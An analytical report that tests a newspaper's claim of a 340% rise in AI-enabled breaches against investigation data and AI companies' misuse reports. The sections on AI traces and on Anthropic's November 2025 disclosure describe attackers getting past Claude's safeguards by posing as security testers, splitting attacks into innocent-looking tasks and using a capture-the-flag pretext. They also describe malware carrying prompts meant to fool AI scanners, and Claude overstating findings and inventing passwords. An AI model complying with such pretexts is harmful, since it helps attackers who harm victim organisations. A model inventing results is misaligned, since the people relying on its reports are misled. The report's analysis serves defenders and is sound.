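According to the Khaleej Times, JPMorgan Chase disclosed on 3 December 2025 that attackers had made unauthorised trades totalling $267 million. They had supposedly got past the bank's telephone checks with a synthetic voice that also reproduced the customer's way of speaking. Web searches found no independent report of this, though they did not cover the bank's filings or annual report.

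The fraud's absence from those filings would be weaker evidence than in the UnitedHealth case. JPMorgan earns more than $50 billion a year, so it could reasonably decide that a $267 million fraud was not material to investors. It might also have lost very little if it spotted the $267 million of unauthorised share purchases within the hour and sold the shares again. Banks must also report suspected fraud to the authorities, but those reports are confidential.

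The missing record is more significant because the newspaper said JPMorgan had "disclosed" the attack, rather than that an insider had leaked it. According to the report, the largest US bank announced on a particular day that a cloned voice had beaten its security checks. Such an announcement should be easy to find, because financial journalists follow JPMorgan closely and other banks that identify customers by telephone would have wanted to know how the attackers did it.

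Criminals do use voice cloning for fraud, so the method is plausible. That does little to support this particular case, because a mistaken report could also describe a plausible method. A statement from the bank would be much stronger evidence, but the Khaleej Times did not quote one.

### PharmaSiphon

The Khaleej Times gave the fewest details about its oldest example. It reported that malware called PharmaSiphon used machine learning to find a drug company's most valuable data and copied it unnoticed for 127 days. The newspaper did not name the victim, country, investigators or suspects, or estimate the loss.

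Web searches found no independent record of PharmaSiphon, but they did not specifically cover malware databases. CERT-EU's brief for February 2026 does not mention it either, but the brief mostly covers events that became public that month, and the theft supposedly came to light in November.

A real theft of this kind could easily stay out of the public record. Breach notification laws mainly protect personal data, so a company that loses chemical formulas or trial results often has no duty to tell the public, and it has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Security companies also sometimes give the same malware different names, so researchers could have documented PharmaSiphon under another name.

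The name PharmaSiphon is the most promising lead, because analysts usually name malware so that they can share information about it. Lookout, for example, found the name DarkSword in the malware's code, agreed with Google and iVerify to use it, and published technical signs that defenders could use to recognise the attack. If PharmaSiphon was in circulation, a similar analysis may exist, though perhaps only for a security company's paying customers.

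The reported behaviour doesn't establish that the malware used AI. The newspaper presented the copying of data during normal business hours and at normal traffic levels as evidence of sophistication, but malware needs only a schedule and a limit on transfer speed to do that. Sorting files by commercial value could involve machine learning or just a list of keywords. Given the 127 days, the intrusion began between late June and late July 2025, well before the six months the newspaper was writing about.

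### What the examples mean for the 340% figure

Even if all five examples had been accurate, they would not have established a 340% rise, because the newspaper listed no attacks from an earlier period for comparison. Five such attacks could also occur in a year when AI-enabled breaches fell.

The examples also do not support the claim that the war accelerated the rise. The newspaper dated four of the five before the first strike on Iran, and DarkSword was already in use by then. The newspaper did not attribute any of the five to Iran.

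However, the examples are a useful test of the article's reliability. The Khaleej Times gave no source for the 340%, so readers have to rely on the newspaper's own checking, which was poor where outsiders can verify it. Google, Lookout and iVerify had published their findings on DarkSword 13 days before the article appeared, and the Change Healthcare figure had been public for months. Looking up either would have revealed the conflict. The article contains too little information to tell whether the mistakes came from a bad source or from hasty summarising, but in either case it would be unwise to assume that the newspaper checked the 340% more carefully than the examples.

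The missing records deserve less weight, and how much less depends on how likely a search would be to find a real event of that kind. Suppose a reader starts out thinking an event is as likely to be real as not. If a search would find 99 of 100 real events like it, an empty search cuts the probability that it is real from 50% to about 1%. If a search would find only 3 in 10, the probability falls to about 41%. The blackout is close to the first case and PharmaSiphon to the second. UnitedHealth and JPMorgan fall in between, and nobody should treat those two as disproved until someone has checked the official records.

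These problems count against the article more than against the Rayad study. The newspaper did not attribute its list of attacks to Rayad Group or to Ayub, so a reporter could have compiled it from elsewhere. The errors in the list would be a serious reason to doubt the 340% figure if both came from the same source, but they would not be evidence about the study's methods if only the figure came from the study.

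The weak examples are also not evidence that AI-enabled breaches are rare, since the newspaper could have chosen better ones. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues describe a large theft of data from nine Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to process information about hundreds of servers and finish the job much faster.

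## How anyone can tell that an attacker used AI

Breach investigators usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI. An attacker can use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write an email, a program or a command. The victim's logs record what arrived, but not who or what wrote it. Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* covers a year of AI-enabled attacks that the security company Check Point studied. In most of them, people learned that AI was used from the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not from the victim's security tools.

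A count of AI-enabled breaches therefore depends heavily on how careless the attackers were and whose AI they used. A more thorough investigation can also raise the count, even if attackers change nothing.

| Trace | Who can see it | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that contacts a language model | Analysts with a copy of the malware; the AI provider | The attacker built AI into the malware | AI that the attacker used only in preparation |
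| Malware that uses AI programs on the victim's machine | The victim, if it keeps detailed logs | AI took part in the theft itself | Machines without such programs |
| Deepfake call | The person called; anyone with a recording | The voice or face was synthetic | Calls that nobody recorded |
| Style of the code | Malware analysts | Little on its own | Code that the attacker has tidied up |
| AI company's usage logs | The company | What an account asked for and received | Other companies' models and privately run ones |
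| Well-written phishing email | The recipient | Nothing either way | Not applicable |

### Malware that uses AI while it runs

The clearest technical evidence comes from malware that contacts a language model during an attack. Such malware has to contain the instructions it sends to the model, and often a key to an account with an AI service, so an analyst who obtains a copy can read both. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes five malicious programs with some connection to AI, three of which Google had seen in real operations.

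PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was experimental malware. It contained a key to Gemini, Google's model, and was meant to use Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. But its author had disabled the self-update function, and Google concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a device. PROMPTFLUX shows that somebody was developing AI-enabled malware, but it wouldn't count as a breach.

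APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware in real attacks against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image-generation program while it queried the language model Qwen for commands to collect documents and details of the computer. It ran whatever commands came back and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in live operations. The evidence that the attackers used AI is about as strong as it could be, but it doesn't show that the attack depended on AI, because the commands did routine jobs that malware authors have long been able to program themselves.

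The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and probably used stolen access tokens to do so. An investigator who traced the account might therefore find another victim instead of the attacker.

FRUITSHELL, another of the five programs, contains prompts for language models that are meant to get it past security products that use AI to examine suspicious files. An analyst who searched malware for prompts might count it as AI-enabled, though the prompts show only that its author expected defenders to use AI.

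A test based on this kind of malware would miss every attacker who used AI only before the attack, for example to write the malware or research the target. It would also find very few cases. Google first found such malware in 2025, so a handful of later cases could produce a large percentage increase.

The malware QUIETVAULT steals the credentials that software developers use to access their code. It then prompts AI programs already installed on the victim's machine to search for other secrets. The victim is best placed to notice, because the AI program may keep a history of its prompts and the operating system may log what that program opened. The request could look to the AI company like an ordinary search by a paying customer. QUIETVAULT could presumably still steal the developer's credentials on a machine with no AI program installed, so the same malware could cause both AI-enabled and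 ordinary breaches.

### Voices, emails and code

A recording of a deepfake call can be good evidence because specialists can examine it for signs of synthesis, although a poor telephone line makes that harder. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) reports that criminals can now forge voices, faces and video cheaply and use them at scale to commit fraud, defeat identity checks and infiltrate companies. Without a recording, investigators have only an employee's memory that the caller sounded like the boss, and a talented mimic could have sounded like the boss too. For the fraud at JPMorgan Chase that the Khaleej Times described, the most useful evidence would be a recording of the call, which probably only the bank would have.

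A well-written phishing email usually doesn't prove that the attacker used AI. Spelling mistakes used to give many phishing emails away. A chatbot can avoid them, but so can a competent writer or a criminal who copies a real message from a bank. Clumsy emails don't rule AI out either, since an attacker can ask for a casual style or edit the result. The claim that 83% of phishing campaigns contain AI-generated text is therefore presumably an estimate based on the wording of the emails, not a count of campaigns in which somebody confirmed the use of AI.

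Style is a little more informative in code. Lookout argued that AI had helped write some of DarkSword partly because the code had emoji and tidy comments, which chatbots tend to add. But ordinary programmers use chatbots too, and attackers often reuse other people's code, so the style may show only how someone, not necessarily the attacker, wrote that part of the program.

Experts can also miss the use of AI. Check Point's researchers initially thought that a team had spent several months building VoidLink, a sophisticated toolkit for controlling infected computers. They later discovered that one developer had produced its roughly 88,000 lines of working code in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool, according to Defense One. If the researchers had stopped at their first assessment, any breach involving VoidLink would have been recorded as one without AI.

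Mistakes are often better evidence of AI use than style is. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that attackers have left prompts in their malware and left servers open to view. In a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer, a single hacker did most of the work with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. The AI rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds, which would be very fast for a person. An analyst at another security company noticed that the AI might have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom. Criminals will presumably learn to avoid such mistakes, and investigators could then recognise fewer AI-enabled attacks even as the real number rises.

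### What AI companies can see

An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do, often long before there is a victim, so usage logs are the best source on how attackers use AI. They sometimes also contain details about the attacker's own systems. For instance, an Iranian state-backed group gave Gemini a script containing the address and encryption key of the group's server, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

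Intent is harder to judge, because attackers and legitimate users can ask the same questions. Google found a China-linked attacker who told Gemini that the questions were for a capture-the-flag competition, a legal contest in which people practise hacking. An AI company that relies on the wording of requests will miss some attackers and suspect some innocent customers, so it needs other evidence, such as a connection to a known victim.

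The logs cover only the company's own models. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) lists other ways to get AI, including stolen accounts, tools that criminals sell to one another and free models that attackers run on their own computers. Attackers still tend to prefer the big commercial services. An analyst told Axios that open-source models require too much expertise and computing power for many hackers. But downloadable models are catching up in hacking ability, and no AI company monitors what people do with them on their own computers.

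### The study of 793 attackers

The most informative study of usage logs comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Verizon, a US telecommunications company that publishes an annual report on data breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) summarises the results. The study covered 793 attackers who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and whom Anthropic penalised for breaking its rules. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. Some sought help with as many as 40 or 50, as TechTarget also reported.

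*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a longer version of the study with an extra month of data, explains the method. It covers 832 accounts. Anthropic had banned more, but used only those with enough detail to analyse. For each account, it summarised the activity, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Typical entries are writing malware, disguising files and searching a network for user accounts. The median in this version is 16 techniques per account.

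Verizon also checked how often the techniques appeared in known malware. The median technique had 55 known malware examples, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one example or none. theCUBE Research adds that phishing accounted for 44% of the techniques for getting into a network. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". It also warned that this assessment might already be obsolete, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

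The catalogue makes AI-enabled attacks look more familiar than they are. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 of their observations into its existing entries, but it has no entry for an AI agent that links the steps of an attack and decides what to do next, which they consider the most dangerous use of AI. An attack that uses only familiar techniques can still be new if software carries out the whole sequence with little human help.

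The study can't show what share of breaches involve AI, because its sample includes only people who used AI. Anthropic found them through their use of Claude. Not every account represents a breach, either. The researchers designed their risk score so that an attacker who developed working malware would score points even if there was no known victim.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67% of the 832 attackers used Claude to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. An investigator examining one of the malware attacks would find the malware but probably no sign that Claude had helped write it.

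The study does report a trend for roughly the period the claim covers. Between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, the share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. If both halves had contained the same number of accounts, the number of such attackers would have risen by about 70%. That is a substantial rise but far short of 340%, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The ratings also cover only how attackers used one company's model, so they neither confirm nor refute a figure for breaches.

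### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The best-known AI-enabled attack of the period was also discovered through usage logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

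The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own and gave these to several copies of Claude at once. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

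Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The victims would have found it very hard to tell that the attackers were using AI, because the attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available tools that human hackers and legitimate testers also use. Anthropic could tell that Claude was doing the work because it saw thousands of requests, several a second at peak, and because Claude took in far more data than it wrote out for anyone to read. A victim might have noticed the speed, but ordinary scripts are also fast.

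The public evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (November 2025)* (2025) repeats the main facts but cites the company's announcement, so it isn't a second investigation. Anthropic did not name the victims, so its account is hard to check independently. Still, the company had the logs, described the method in detail and reported weaknesses in its own safeguards, which makes its account much better evidence than an anonymous anecdote.

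The Khaleej Times left the campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November out of its list of five attacks. Its example for November was PharmaSiphon, which is much less well documented. Whether the campaign belongs in the 340% figure depends on how its unknown compilers dated breaches. The disclosure fell within the newspaper's six-month period, but Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before that period began. The choice of date could matter a great deal in a small sample. If the campaign's "handful" of breaches means five, including them would double a starting count of five.

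### AI at every stage of an attack

By July 2026, attackers had used AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing targets to stealing data, according to Check Point findings reported in Defense One. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift from using AI to prepare attacks to using it for the hands-on work inside a victim's network. It adds that this practice has spread from states to ordinary criminals. In some intrusions, AI issued thousands of commands across dozens of sessions with little human direction, although a Check Point executive said hacking was not yet fully autonomous.

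Check Point (2026) established that attackers use AI at every stage of an attack, but did not show that they usually do. The report is based on real incidents, case studies and telemetry, the records that security products collect automatically. Case studies are good evidence that something happens but poor evidence of how often. The findings are therefore compatible with the small share of Claude users who sought help inside a network.

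Later logs suggest that the change was real and fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found the November campaign's approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone. AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the hacking operations it describes. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical misuse, so the report doesn't show how often attackers in general use AI this way.

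In one of those cases, Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group with DarkSword among its tools had used Claude at every point in its operations, including to rebuild malware that security products had detected. The case shows that investigators can learn much more from logs than from an emoji on a server, but it doesn't establish that Claude wrote DarkSword or that every group with a copy used AI.

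In another case, criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who identified the attacker only by the account in the logs would have blamed the first victim.

### How a loose definition produced 80%

The share of attacks that researchers attribute to AI depends heavily on whether they classify individual attacks or whole groups of attackers. The ransomware paper by Siegel and colleagues, from MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, classified groups. It reported that 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays, came from "AI-enabled" groups, or 80.83%. The 2,272 were all the attacks in 2024 by eight groups, from LockBit's 815 to FunkSec's 74. If a group had used AI for anything, the paper counted every attack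 it made.

The total is just as odd, because it exactly equals the number of 2024 attacks by ten groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa. Elsewhere the paper lists all ten as "AI-associated", which would make the AI-enabled share 100%. Under the narrower label, the share is the percentage of the ten groups' attacks that the eight carried out.

Labelling whole groups as AI users is also a poor way to measure growth. Applied to the paper's counts for 2023, the method attributes 2,262 of 2,751 attacks, or 82%, to groups that use AI, so the share would have fallen slightly in 2024. But the count can also rise sharply just because analysts learn more about the attackers. If they had known at first only that RansomHub used AI, and learned about the other seven groups later, their count for 2024 would have jumped from 548 attacks to 2,272, a 315% increase. CrowdStrike's 89% rise, which also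 rests on labelling attackers, could be inflated in the same way, though nothing suggests an error this large.

Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reported that the MIT-linked paper included no dataset and did not define "AI-enabled". The paper cited CISA warnings that did not mention AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that some of the gangs had operated before the boom in generative AI. The paper also gave the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as examples of AI-powered attacks. It advised companies to use AI to measure cyber risk, and Safe Security sells software that does this.

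The paper was dated 10 April 2025, and MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture* confirms the withdrawal and reports that MIT promised a revised version. According to TechRadar, Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but the paper had presented its 80% figure as a measurement.

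The critics were right to object to the 80% figure, because the paper offered no proof of it. Their own experience was weaker evidence than it sounded. Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and many professionals agreed, but people who respond to ransomware can seldom tell whether the attacker used a chatbot. JadePuffer has since provided a clear example of an AI ransomware incident.

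The paper overstated what it had counted. Its total covered attacks by groups that it said used AI, but its title and summary described 80% of ransomware attacks as driven by AI, which implies that someone had examined each attack. Sivesind (2025) repeated the stronger claim in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, writing that AI had "powered" the attacks.

Verizon's 2026 report led to a similar overstatement. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of software flaws "in an AI world". That figure counts breaches by how the intruders got in, whether or not they used AI, but the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reported AI-assisted attacks in 31% of breaches.

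## What breach investigations found

The large collections of investigated breaches sort cases mainly by how the intruder got in, not by whether AI helped, so they can't directly confirm or refute a 340% rise. They are better evidence on related figures, such as the Rayad study's median of 387 days to discover an intruder. Investigators usually discover intruders far sooner. One of the largest investigators concluded that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI.

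Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations by Google's incident-response business. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks more than 280 named attackers, and Microsoft (2026) relies heavily on telemetry from its own products. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) describes a smaller set of cases, all from a single consultancy.

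| Source | Sample | Period | Overlap with October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | January to December 2025 | Three months |
| Verizon | Over 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | One month |
| CrowdStrike | Operations by the attackers it tracks | 2025, compared with 2024 | Three months |
| DLA Piper, on S-RM | Over 800 incidents | 2025 | Three months |
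| Microsoft | Over 165 trillion security signals a day | July 2025 to June 2026 | All six months |

Only Microsoft's data extends into the war. The other data ends at least two months before the first strike on Iran, so it can be used to test whether AI-enabled breaches rose, but not whether the war accelerated the rise.

Verizon's latest total is about 80% higher than the 12,195 breaches that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives for the previous edition. The increase does not show that more breaches occurred, because Verizon had also recruited more contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data from large extortion and espionage campaigns.

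### How long intruders stay hidden

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The Rayad study's median for AI-enabled intrusions is almost 28 times as long. Slight differences between forensic firms' clients could not explain a gap that large.

Spies stay hidden much longer than most criminals. Mandiant's median time undetected was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The IT workers are probably the closest measured comparison for the Rayad figure, because some of them use AI. CrowdStrike reports that a North Korean group it calls Famous Chollima used AI-generated personas to expand its insider operations. The Rayad median is more than three times as long as Mandiant's 122 days.

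Dwell times do reach that range in cases involving one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM. They averaged 393 days, according to Mandiant. That is a mean, so the median may well have been lower. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way back in. Spies install it on network equipment that can't run the monitoring software companies use on ordinary computers.

Espionage cases alone would not produce a median of 387 days, since half of Mandiant's were discovered within 122 days. To reach that median, a firm would need one intrusion that lasted at least 387 days for every ordinary intrusion it discovers within weeks. Even if half of all BRICKSTORM cases lasted that long, almost all of the firm's cases would have to involve BRICKSTORM.

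This would be much easier with a very small sample. In a sample of five, the median is the third-longest case, so three old espionage cases would be enough, however short the other two were.

The way the firm acquired or classified its cases could also have raised the median. Some clients may have hired it because they had already found signs of an old intrusion. Long intrusions give attackers more time to make mistakes that reveal their use of AI, so investigators may recognise AI mostly in long cases. Or the firm may have counted the days until it removed the intruder rather than the days until discovery. With any of these explanations, the 387-day median could be accurate for the firm's cases but misleading about AI-enabled intrusions in general.

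Investigators also have trouble dating very old break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) noted that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so when an intruder has been inside for over a year, the record of the break-in is usually gone. Rayad Group would have needed older evidence in at least half of its cases, such as archived logs or file dates, but sophisticated intruders wipe logs and disguise file dates. The firm may have overcome these problems, but it would have to explain how in the study.

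Missing logs may also lead Mandiant to underestimate how long its longest intrusions lasted. That would barely change its median of 14 days, because a 900-day intrusion recorded as 90 days would still be above the median.

Mandiant's median dwell time is short partly because in 44% of its ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. A study that left out ransomware would therefore find longer dwell times, though Mandiant's espionage cases suggest those times would still be well short of 387 days.

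### How much AI contributed in 2025

Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures", and did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". But it confirmed that attackers were using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware, and one of its own investigations involved QUIETVAULT.

Mandiant's conclusion deserves considerable weight because the company has evidence from breach victims and works with Google's threat researchers, who can see how attackers misuse Gemini. But the conclusion is a professional judgement about whether AI caused breaches. It is not a count of those breaches, and it doesn't address how often attackers used AI.

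If an attacker uses a chatbot to prepare a convincing story for a company's help desk, and the staff hand over a password without checking who is calling, the breach results from a human failure but is also AI-enabled under a broad definition. AI-enabled breaches in this broad sense could therefore have multiplied in 2025 even if Mandiant is right. A 340% rise in breaches that could not have happened without AI would be much harder to reconcile with Mandiant's view, unless such breaches were very rare to begin with.

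Verizon checked its breach data for an effect of AI on phishing, the entry method with which the 793 attackers in the Claude study most often sought help. Phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%, but it should have grown if AI had made phishing much more successful. Verizon suggested that AI may help inexperienced groups write competent messages in English or another language without making them any more successful against companies. It added that AI may have made fraud against individuals more successful, but its data does not cover such fraud.

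This test is useful but not conclusive. If every kind of breach became more common, phishing could cause many more breaches while its share of the total stayed the same. Attackers could also have good reason to use AI if it saved them time, even without changing their results.

### CrowdStrike's 89% rise

CrowdStrike's figure is the best-known estimate of growth in AI-enabled attacks, although it classifies attackers rather than individual attacks. In the text of its announcement, CrowdStrike reports that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their operations by 89% in 2025. If one such group carried out 100 operations in 2024 and 189 in 2025, its activity would have risen by 89% whether AI helped with one of the 189 or all of them.

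The company blurred the distinction itself in the subheading of the same announcement, which reports an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks". Readers will naturally take this to mean that AI played a part in each attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* opens with the same idea but later quotes the phrase about adversaries.

Some of the growth may have had little to do with AI. Famous Chollima, one of the three groups that CrowdStrike names as examples of AI use, more than doubled its activity in 2025. AI-generated personas may have helped, but recruiting more people would have helped too. Either way, all of the group's extra operations would count toward the total.

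A fairer test would compare groups that use AI with groups that don't. The closest comparison in the announcement is a 38% rise in activity linked to China. If other attackers' activity rose at that rate, activity by AI-enabled groups ended up about 37% higher than it would have been at the same rate (1.89 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.37). This difference would not establish that AI caused the extra activity. Busy, well-funded groups may be quicker to adopt AI, and analysts who study them closely are more likely to notice that they use it.

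According to Infosecurity Magazine, CrowdStrike's analysts found that attackers were using AI to improve existing methods rather than invent new ones. One example was the malware LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. The analysts saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware.

CrowdStrike also links AI to the speed of attacks. Criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they entered, 65% faster than in 2024. AI may well have contributed, but attacks can also speed up for other reasons. Mandiant found that the median time between one group's break-in and a second group's access to the same network fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributed the change to closer cooperation between groups. Those that specialise in breaking in used to sell access on underground markets, but now they often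 install a partner's malware during the break-in.

### How 31% became the share of breaches caused by AI

Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. The figure excludes breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access.

The confusion began with Verizon's announcement of 19 May 2026, which used the phrase "in an AI world". In one sentence, Verizon noted two separate facts, that AI-detected flaws were in the news and that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in. Reuters merged the two in an updated story the same day, which Devdiscourse carried. The story opened with the claim that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials, and its headline changed the phrase to "AI-related data breaches".

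Three days later, ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber response team, added a number to the mistake, writing in its headline that 31% of breaches involved AI-assisted attacks. Its text correctly gave 31% as the share involving software flaws. The Reuters story also included Verizon's conclusion that AI mainly helped attackers automate familiar techniques. Anyone who read either article to the end could have spotted the problem, but many people see only headlines.

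Someone who repeated this mistake across Verizon's last two editions would report that AI-enabled breaches rose by more than 150% in a year, without a single confirmed case of AI use. They would count about 2,400 breaches as AI-enabled in the previous edition (20% of 12,195) and about 6,200 in the latest (31% of the roughly 20,000 that qualify).

The increase in exploited flaws has good explanations that do not involve AI. Companies fell behind on repairs. Of the flaws Verizon examined from CISA's list of those known to be exploited, companies had fully fixed only 26% in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. One reason was that the typical company had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Verizon's bulk collection of data from extortion campaigns may also have raised the share, because a gang can use one flaw in a popular product against hundreds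 of companies.

Many of the flaws are also old. Attackers had recently exploited 991 listed flaws, and they targeted almost half of these nearly every day. Only a fifth of the flaws targeted this often were registered in 2024 or 2025, so attackers did not need AI to discover the rest. In Mandiant's investigations, exploited flaws have been the most common way in for six consecutive years, since well before attackers had capable language models.

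AI probably contributed something, since 32% of the entry techniques that attackers sought Claude's help with involved exploiting flaws. A chatbot can turn a published description of a flaw, even an old one, into working attack code. Verizon considered this worrying because exploitation was growing so fast, but it did not estimate how many breaches AI had caused.

Verizon also warned that AI was becoming more important in 2026 and that its data predated the newest models. This is a sensible caution about the present, but it gives little support to the 340% figure, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that caused the most alarm about hacking, on 7 April 2026, a week after the Khaleej Times article appeared.

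### Microsoft's data for the war months

Microsoft's 2026 report best matches the period of the claim because it covers July 2025 to June 2026, which includes the first four months of the war. In a post summarising the report for security managers, a Microsoft employee wrote that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remained low and that people still meaningfully directed most complex intrusions (Microsoft, 2026).

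The narrow category "AI-orchestrated" covers attacks in which AI coordinates the steps, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but not those in which a chatbot only wrote the email. Such attacks could also be few and still have risen by a large percentage. However, the finding makes it unlikely that autonomous AI had caused a large wave of breaches by June 2026. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion, JadePuffer, came in July.

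Microsoft's figures on how attackers got in are more favourable to the claim. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported that phishing rose from 7% of incidents to 23% in a year, and that exploitation of public-facing applications, such as websites and remote-access services, rose from 15% to 24%. According to Coker, both increases were probably linked to AI, but the link is an inference from the timing and from what AI can do.

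The phishing figure could conceivably be consistent with a very large rise in AI-enabled incidents. If attackers used AI in half of the phishing incidents in the first year and in all of them in the second, the AI-enabled share of incidents would rise from 3.5% to 23%, more than sixfold. But these rates of AI use are made up, and the rise would take a year, not six months.

However, a change in labels might explain much of Microsoft's increase. While phishing grew, the share of incidents in a separate category, social engineering, fell from 15% to 7%. Phishing is a form of social engineering, so the company must have counted some kinds of deception separately, and analysts may have moved cases from one category to the other. The combined share of the two categories rose from 22% to 30%, far less than the tripling in phishing alone.

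Other investigators did not see a phishing surge in 2025. Phishing's share stayed flat in Verizon's data. In Mandiant's, email phishing fell from 14% to 6%, while voice phishing, in which the attacker calls the victim, jumped to 11%. The companies have different customers and define phishing differently. Microsoft's data also runs six months past Mandiant's, so phishing may have surged in early 2026. If it did, the investigation reports for 2026 should show it too.

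Microsoft's year-to-year comparisons can't isolate the war's effect because they combine eight months of data from before the war with four months from during it. Its figures by country are a little more informative. Microsoft (2025) put Israel's share of the cyber activity affecting its customers at 3.5% in the first half of 2025. According to Coker, Israel's share of attacks in the 2026 report was 7.6%, more than double the earlier figure and second only to the United States.

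The United Arab Emirates also moved up, from ninth place with 2.0% in the first half of 2025 to sixth in the first half of 2026, according to Gulf News' *AI, identity attacks reshape cyber threats as UAE faces rising risks* (2026). Taiwan, in fourth place, had 3.9%. If the two rankings come from the same list, the UAE's share was no higher than Taiwan's, so it at most roughly doubled.

These increases are consistent with a wartime surge in the region. But they are changes in each country's share of the total, and they include attacks that didn't use AI. Two of the six months also came before the war.

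Microsoft's conclusions about defence are similar to Mandiant's. Coker quotes Microsoft's red team, the employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, as saying that most of what they exploit in identity systems "has nothing to do with AI". Usually, too many accounts had more access than they needed. Attackers may use AI to find such accounts faster, but a company can remove the excess access without knowing whether they do.

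### The claim that 84% of attacks used AI

In October 2026, International Business Times' *The Vast Majority of Cyber Attacks Now Involve AI, Report Shows* (2026) put the share of attacks that used AI at 84%. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, for which Semperis, a company that sells protection for systems that control logins, surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. It therefore reflects what respondents believed about ransomware attacks on their organisations, not what investigators established about cyberattacks in general.

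The 84% figure appears to be the sum of two different results. Forty per cent of respondents reported an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44% reported that attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. In the second group, AI may have been only the target. A criminal who tricks a company's AI assistant into revealing a password, for example, has not necessarily used AI to plan or carry out the attack. If the definition covers only the attacker's own tools, the survey supports a figure of 40%.

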